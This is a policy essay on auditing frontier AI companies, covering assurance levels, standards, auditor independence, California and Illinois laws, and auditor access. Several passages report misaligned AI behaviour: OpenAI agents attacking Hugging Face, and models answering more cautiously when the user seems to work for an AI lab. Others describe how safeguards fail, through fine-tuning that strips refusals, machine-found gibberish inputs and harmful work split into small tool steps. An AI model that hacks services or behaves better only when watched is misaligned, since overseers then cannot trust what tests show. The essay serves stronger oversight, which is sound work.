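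At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat. The methods include tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to check for hidden modifications. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to trust each other's commitments on AI.

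The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, so auditors can already do it, and it is a clear improvement on self-assessment. The paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. The newest systems are the least understood, so a mistaken audit could do more harm, which makes the extra cost of AAL-2 easier to justify.

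Feasibility seems to have shaped the recommendation as much as risk did. Auditors at both recommended levels assume that the company is not deceiving them, even though developers in a close race have the strongest incentive to deceive. But the paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. It estimated that, with prompt and significant investment, the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 late that year. A legislature that required either level now would probably get AAL-2 audits labelled as AAL-3 or AAL-4.

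The authors acknowledge that the levels are also preliminary sketches. Some of the authors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market. Even so, the scheme would improve a mandate like the one in Illinois, which does not require an audit report to state a level of assurance. Without one, a reader may give a three-week check the same weight as a six-month investigation.

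### Why the whole company is in scope

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's internal use of AI, information security and decision-making as well as its released products. They want to prevent what they call *abstraction errors*, in which auditors are right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk.

A developer usually runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled while engineers use a less restricted version on the company's own servers.

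Product security can be similarly misleading. A company may guard its public service well but poorly protect its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may do the same work in small steps when other software lets it use tools over a long period. A small change after the audit, such as a looser filter or a new tool, can also alter the system's behavior even if the model stays the same.

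A company's decision-making matters partly because it helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. Good test results mean less if the team that produced them would have lost a bonus by delaying the release. Interviews and records can show who had the power to stop a release and whether anyone ever used it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about what happens when commercial pressure overrides safety concerns and regulators defer to a company's own certification.

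The main objection to a wider audit is that it may be vaguer. An auditor can repeat a hacking test and compare the scores, but has no comparable measure of a company's "safety culture", so the company could reasonably dispute criticism of its culture. Examining the whole company also takes more time from a small pool of experts. But the errors described above concern particular facts, such as which models staff use and who can copy the weights. An auditor can start with those facts and treat broader judgments about culture as supporting evidence.

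### International standards for AI management

The best-known international standard in this area is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to manage its work on AI. Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI, from a small software vendor to a frontier developer, can seek certification.

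A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certification of AI management is a new market, so the people who do it need specific competence criteria. IEC (2025) classes the work as third-party conformity assessment, meaning the certifier is outside the company.

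A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 can show that a company has assigned responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its own procedures. But a management standard does not limit how much help a model may give someone building a weapon, or specify how to measure that help. The developer in the hacking example could hold a valid certificate and still test each task only once.

Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the quality management duty in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not match what the act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard that focuses on compliance with the act.

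### The European harmonised standards

A *harmonised standard* is a set of technical specifications for meeting legal requirements, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that the company meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they prove otherwise.

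In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

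The first standard in the set, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on July 12, 2026, and gained legal effect on October 14, when it was listed in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development in October, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". An auditor of a hiring tool can now use EN 18286 to check how the vendor controls and documents its work, but has no harmonised standard for the tool's accuracy or the quality of its data.

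By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity.

A listed standard shifts the burden of proof, so a weak one would protect companies that meet it, and it matters who takes part in the drafting. The civil society organization Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to ensure greater openness. Access to finished standards is also a problem, since ISO charges the public 159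 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what a certifier has to do.

### What "generally accepted" can mean

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards." In American finance, that term already refers to rules for the auditor's conduct, including how to plan the work, gather evidence and document it. Separate rules, called generally accepted accounting principles, govern how a company must prepare its accounts. Frontier safety has no equivalent of the accounting principles, so an Illinois auditor must assess a developer largely against the developer's own framework.

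The phrase can still have some content. At a minimum, an auditor could follow ordinary practice in other fields by collecting enough evidence to support each conclusion and keeping records that let a second auditor repeat the work. The auditor could also borrow from ISO/IEC 42006 on competence. A more specific source is AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends AEF-1, wants evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, what limits the company placed on access and publication, and any financial ties.

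These sources would make an audit more honest and easier to check, but none of them would settle whether the hacking test needs one attempt or ten. Early practice will probably decide that. If the first firms in Illinois check only the paperwork, that method could become "generally accepted" simply because everyone uses it.

A drafter can reduce this danger by putting a few lasting goals in the mandate and leaving the methods to guidance that an official body can revise. For example, the law could require auditors to confirm that they tested the version in use, to make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, and to test safeguards against determined attackers. An auditor who accepted a single attempt per task would struggle to claim that the work met these goals. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before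 seeing any results, so that neither side can adjust the standard to fit the findings.

### Fitting the purpose or meeting a fixed minimum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, favors a more flexible approach. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, and that they should be "fit-for-purpose", with the developer choosing their timing and depth according to the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. The report describes voluntary practice among member companies and excludes regulatory compliance, so it does not argue against a legal minimum, though companies could easily use its reasoning to do so.

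The Forum distinguishes three purposes, and the hacking example shows how much depends on the choice between them:

- *Confirmation* examines the developer's own work. An assessor who simply repeated the test would again see about 10 tasks solved and would confirm the result. One who reviewed the method might ask why the model had only one attempt.
- *Robustness* assessment applies the assessor's own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. This would be the likeliest to reveal the higher score.
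- *Supplementation* adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as specialists in biological weapons. It helps the company to build a better test but is not mainly a check on the company's claims.

There are good reasons for flexibility. A full investigation of a weak model wastes the time of scarce experts, and developers can train their models to do well on any test that the law fixes in advance. Assessing some dangers requires classified knowledge that few assessors have. The Forum also acknowledges that each method has limits. Replication is expensive, and models do not always give the same answer twice. A review of methods on paper cannot catch errors in how staff ran the test.

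The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that models close to one might benefit from independent methods as well. But the first estimate of that distance usually comes from the developer's own test. In the example, 10 solved tasks looks safely below the limit of 25, so the company would order the lighter check, which could easily repeat the mistake. A company with a poor test might therefore receive less scrutiny than one with a good test.

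Brundage and colleagues also value flexibility, but they give it to the auditor, who should be free to choose methods and widen the inquiry as problems appear. This arrangement seems better. A fixed minimum could require AAL-1 audits of every covered developer and AAL-2 audits of the leading ones, with at least some testing by the auditor's own methods in each case, and still leave the choice of tests to the auditor.

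Cost is a weak objection to such a minimum for companies as large as those the Illinois audit duty covers. The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost a developer at the $500 million threshold between 0.06% and 0.12% of its annual revenue, and an AAL-2 audit 0.2% or more. The expected shortage of auditors is a more serious constraint on AAL-2 audits, so a legislature may have to start with the few most advanced developers and extend the requirement as the profession grows.

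## Choosing, licensing and paying auditors

An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient with the client this year. A company can encourage this without offering a bribe by hiring firms known for leniency, and firms that want the work will try to earn that reputation. Illinois leaves this problem largely in place because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

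Credit ratings offer some evidence of the effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper's own study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is stronger evidence, because it changed the auditing arrangement for a random half of the industrial plants.

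### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

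The court included several safeguards that now appear in proposals for AI audits. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

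The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
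| Repeat checks | No routine checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

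Auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

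Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants responded to honest audits mainly when they risked severe penalties. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

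The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked the results, and repeat checks would be a weak incentive if lenient firms still attracted more clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomize that change separately. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

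In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees, which the plants pay. Software now picks the auditor, so neither plants nor officials have a say in the choice. But 3ie found that in 2019 the Board was still reviewing reports itself and had not introduced repeat checks on site. The experiment provides no estimate of how well this reduced version works, and the researchers' reasoning suggests that it would work less well than the full one.

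### Reducing the company's influence over its auditor

The simplest remedy is to ban financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, along with fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does. This removes the most direct conflicts, but auditors still have a reason to please clients who might rehire them. A firm that charges $1 million for an annual audit and expects to keep the client for five years has $4 million in later fees at stake when it writes its first report.

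Brundage and colleagues would add public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. They suggest that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the company pays the auditor directly. These measures help outsiders spot a compromised auditor, but the company still decides whom to hire.

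Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same company. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's old rules limited each audit firm to three years with a plant, and false reporting was still widespread. A lenient auditor who loses one client to rotation can use the same reputation for leniency to win another. Rotation also loses the auditor's knowledge of the company, which matters more at an AI developer than at a dye factory.

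A central fund stops the company from withholding payment, but it achieves little if the company can still choose the auditor. Random assignment removes that choice. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor directly, which makes it easier to match specialists to a company's risks, but companies may try to influence the officials who decide. A random draw from a regulator's shortlist would keep most of the advantages of both methods. A state could use the same draw for auditors who work inside a company, such as those the ASSURE Act would place in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

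Even an independent auditor can be careless, and repeat checks address that weakness. They also help the regulator decide which auditors to keep.

### A market with few companies and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. The Illinois duty will probably apply to only a handful of developers, and few firms are ready to audit them. Random assignment can still work at that scale, as long as more than one firm is qualified. Its main benefit is that a company cannot reward a lenient auditor with more business, and choosing at random from three qualified firms achieves this as well as choosing from 40.

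The draw should happen less often than once a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an auditor of a frontier developer clearly would. A three-year term would let the auditor build knowledge without having to please the company to win a renewal.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places, with the same methods, and compared the results with a numerical limit. At an AI developer, a second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model. Sampling tests would make more sense than sampling whole audits, since 20% of three audits a year is less than one. If each audit contained 50 tests, the second team could repeat ten of them.

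There is no similar way to score an auditor's judgment that a safeguard is adequate. Linking pay to accuracy could therefore push auditors to focus on whatever a second team can measure. It would be safer to limit any bonus to the repeatable tests and have experienced reviewers read the reasoning behind the auditor's other findings.

A small market also makes it harder to punish bad auditors. A regulator can do without one firm out of 40 but may hesitate to lose one out of three, and the firms will know this. On the other hand, each firm's reputation is more visible in a small market. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but point out that US experience shows these incentives are not enough without oversight.

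### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both. Neither requires a company to undergo an audit or changes who pays for one.

SB 813 creates a process for designating *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), auditors the state recognizes as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish application requirements and criteria. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider their technical expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

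The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Working groups will advise on standards and criteria, and must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers have an interest in who audits them.

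The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". No company has to hire an IVO, so designation will matter mainly as a mark of quality, though the law also gives some audits a limited role as evidence in court. The law sets a 2028 deadline for the criteria but no date for the first designation.

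Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* in California from January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must publish their standards and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, disclose in their reports any gaps in the evidence or access they received, and keep supporting documents for at least ten years.

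The independence rules forbid auditors to evaluate their own work or to have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also limit moves between developers and audit firms. An audit firm that hires an engineer from a developer cannot assign her to audit the work she was responsible for there until a year after she left. But an auditor can start negotiating for a job with a developer within days of finishing a report on it.

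The version of the bill analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. Legislators dropped the rule, perhaps to avoid discouraging scarce experts from becoming auditors. Without it, an auditor could write a report to please a company they hope to work for.

Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting requirements largely by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate rules for a profession with long experience of audits. However, an independent accountant may still know little about testing a model for dangerous abilities. The law requires registered firms to assign staff with the necessary specialized knowledge, but accountants can also satisfy that rule by following their professional standards.

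Two details need clarification. The ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit does not specify who employs the auditor. Read literally, the ban could apply to a company's own compliance team, which could never meet the independence rules. The agency could clarify by regulation that such internal checks may continue. It could also clarify which audits are covered by the clause protecting audits that earlier laws require.

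Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, the day California's designation criteria are due and a year before its registry opens, so developers will have to choose their first Illinois auditors without either to guide them. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study and recommend licensing for independent AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

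### Who checks the auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that backed AB 1405, cites the case to show how much an auditor has to lose. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, so the case is at least as good an argument for outside supervision.

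In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress put the auditors of listed companies under the supervision of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may perform these audits, and investigates and fines auditors. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the American model relies on the threat of punishment to discourage false reports. The Gujarat experiment also removed much of the auditors' reward for writing them.

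Deborah Raji's proposed audit oversight board would be the closest AI equivalent to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Brundage and colleagues also want frontier auditors to be "subject to credible oversight" and cite the PCAOB's independence rules as a precedent.

California's registry provides only partial oversight of auditors. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General. But the law does not require the agency to inspect auditors' work routinely or expressly empower it to impose fines. Complaints may be rare, because a company has no reason to complain about a lenient audit and the law does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone else. The most likely source of complaints is the auditor's staff,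 whom the law protects from retaliation if they report violations.

A stronger overseer would inspect a sample of audit files each year and have someone else repeat some of the tests. It would need the power to fine auditors, since removing one from a small market may seem too drastic. It would also need its own conflict-of-interest rules because, as Brundage and colleagues note, many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier AI companies. A unit within an existing agency would probably be enough to oversee a few audits a year, and it could grow with the market.

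### Whether registration came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a hearing in July 2025. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards or professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality and create distrust. Her concern is justified because a registration number on an advertisement looks like official approval, even though the law requires a public statement that it is not an endorsement.

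At the same hearing, the bill's sponsor argued that it made auditors accountable rather than requiring audits of AI systems. The head of the Transparency Coalition compared registered AI auditors to the auditors of companies' financial statements, and called the bill "a good first step". TechEquity Action, another supporter, argued that a new field needs structure to develop standards. The Business Software Alliance had said that audit standards, rules of professional conduct for auditors and sufficient resources were missing. AB 1405 supplies some of those rules of conduct, which makes that part of the complaint an argument for the bill.

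After the hearing, legislators also amended the bill to move the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, and SB 813 now requires the agency to publish criteria for expert auditors a year earlier. On this schedule, the objection seems a weak reason to have no registry, but it is still a good reason not to treat registration as proof of competence. The agency could reduce the confusion by marking which registered auditors are also designated IVOs and explaining the difference.

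### Finding enough qualified auditors

Licensing can only identify people who are already good auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants an audit team to include every role on the development team. Otherwise, he argues, nobody can properly audit the missing roles (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

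That seems too strict to apply to every audit, since an auditor can often test a result they couldn't produce themselves. But it fits the areas where a generalist would find mistakes hardest to spot, such as tests of biological weapons knowledge or changes to a model's training. A firm could keep a permanent core of auditors and bring in specialists for these areas, subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules.

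Strict conflict rules reduce the supply of auditors further. A lifetime ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know how developers work, and a ban on anyone who has ever owned shares would exclude more. A more practical rule would require auditors to sell their shares and wait a fixed period before auditing a former employer. The 12-month rule in AB 1405 takes this approach to past jobs.

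Embedded evaluators would increase the demand for qualified people, because each one works full time with a single company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that developers host outside evaluators with the same kind of access as their own risk teams. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk but require a larger pool of qualified people.

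A mandate guarantees work for auditors, but fees must also cover the cost of a proper audit. Auditors in Gujarat had cut corners when paid less than the job cost, but more of them volunteered for the better-paid experimental scheme than it could use. A state that sets fees for AI audits should therefore base them on the hours and computing power the work requires, and revise them as models become harder to test.

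### Auditors who depend on the developer's own models

AI tools could ease the shortage by reading documents, running tests and searching records for anomalies. But an auditor who uses the developer's own model for this may miss the same faults the developer missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

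- Who controls and pays the auditor?
- Do the auditor's AI tools share a model, software or other components with the system under audit?
- Could the company have altered the evidence without detection?

An audit's overall grade is its lowest individual grade. A separate firm that the developer pays would score 2 on control. If that firm relied on the developer's own model to check the system, it would probably score 0 on shared components, and so 0 overall.

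Adding more tools may not help if they miss the same faults. Suppose the developer's AI system and the auditor's tool each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The probability that both miss the fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, both miss 4% of faults if their errors are unrelated, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they always fail together, in which case the auditor's tool catches nothing that the developer's system missed.

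If the errors of every pair of tools have the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* tools are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions. Ten tools with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 opinions, and adding more tools at that correlation never raises the total above two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent from the same model family, might reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure illustrates the danger using assumed values, including a very high overlap between the two agents' failures, rather than data from a real audit. Even unrelated tools can miss the same faults. In an older experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

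An auditor's apparent affiliation can also affect test results. Krywko reports that in August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average. An evaluator who uses a developer's internal accounts might therefore see slightly better behavior than a customer would, and should repeat important tests through an ordinary account.

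Neither California law mentions auditors' use of AI. However, SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses, and the agency could reasonably apply this to an IVO's use of that company's AI tools. It could require auditors to disclose which models they used and for which conclusions, and to have a person or an unrelated model repeat the most important checks.

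An auditor that uses a rival developer's model might have to send the audited company's secrets to a competitor's servers. The auditor can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. That model may be less capable than the developer's, so the auditor would still need people to examine the difficult cases.

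## Giving auditors access to models, records and staff

Even an independent, well-paid auditor can learn very little if the company controls what the auditor can see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between July 7 and 13. Goyal, Cen and Ho add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

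Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI could still shut the researchers out of the next investigation if it disliked this one. The researchers may have reported everything that mattered and still had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

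This review was not an audit in the strict sense, because OpenAI volunteered for it and there was no standard to pass or fail. But an appointed auditor with no legal right of access could face the same terms. Even in Illinois, where auditors have such a right, how much access it gives them is open to dispute.

### What each kind of access is for

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of access outside evaluators may receive. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of such access. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors see governance records and interview staff.

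| Access | Question it helps to answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product | How does the system behave, and how often does it fail? | A user trains a copy on the answers or spreads ways around the safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | What could an attacker do after getting past the refusals and filters? | Someone uses it for a real attack |
| Word probabilities | How close did the model come to a harmful answer it did not give? | An outsider works out the model's size and design |
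| Weights and internal signals | Does the model have an ability or aim that ordinary tests miss? | Theft of the model |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Could someone restore an ability that the developer tried to suppress? | A leaked recipe for removing safeguards |
| Training data | Where did a bias or a dangerous ability come from? | Exposure of trade secrets and personal data |
| Logs of use | What has the system done, and for whom? | Exposure of users' private conversations |
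| Internal tests and decision records | Did staff report bad results and act on them? | A list of known weaknesses reaches attackers |
| Staff interviews | Does daily practice match the documents? | Disclosure of unrelated secrets |

Charnock and colleagues group model access and information into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At AL2, they can also see some internal signals, fine-tune the model on their own data and read more detailed documentation. At AL3, they get full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information about it. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, these levels describe only what an evaluator can access. Charnock and colleagues propose them because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

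Time can limit an audit as much as access does. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer period has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model until its release. A statute could therefore require a short repeat of the most important tests on the final version.

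### What a run of clean tests proves

Query access is usually the easiest kind to grant, and an auditor who finds no harmful answers can use it to put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If the model answers a proportion *p* of requests harmfully, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to *n* randomly chosen requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time.

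If an auditor runs *n* tests and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That may be reassuring for a tool with a few thousand users, but a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day could stay within that bound and still fail 100,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

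The calculation works only if the auditor draws tests independently from the requests that matter. Suppose the model never fails on the 95% of requests that are routine but fails on 10% of the rest, for a true failure rate of 0.5%. An auditor who drew 3,000 requests at random would expect about 15 failures and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing none. If the company instead supplies 3,000 routine requests, the auditor sees no failures and calculates a bound of 0.1%, one-fifth of the true rate. More tests from the same source would push the bound further below the true rate.

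A company can invalidate the inference in other ways. It can train the model on the test questions, run 6,000 tests and hand over only the clean results, or pad a small set of tests with rewordings. If 3,000 tests are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which give a bound of about 10%.

The auditor therefore needs to control the sample. One method is to draw requests at random from logs of real use. If the company cannot show users' conversations to outsiders, the auditor could write the rule for selecting requests and check that the company's staff remove only personal details from those selected.

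Auditors can learn little about attackers from even a perfect random sample, because attackers search for the rare request that works. An auditor who wants to know whether safeguards will hold has to search for such requests too.

### The case against relying on queries alone

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this search is much harder with only black-box access, meaning that auditors can send inputs and read outputs. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private systems had little more than that. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated.

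A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones might cause failures. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the results to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of the most effective attacks found this way look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

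White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. Auditors can therefore fine-tune a model to find out what it can still do. An auditor who can only query the model may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only look for a pattern in the answers. If an auditor with white-box access found nothing in the model's internal signals that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike.

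"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, documentation and internal test results. These records can reveal shortcuts in development and help auditors choose tests the developer has not run.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence of how a system behaves, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, because some audits can require more than the minimum, though Cen and Alur did not specify when.

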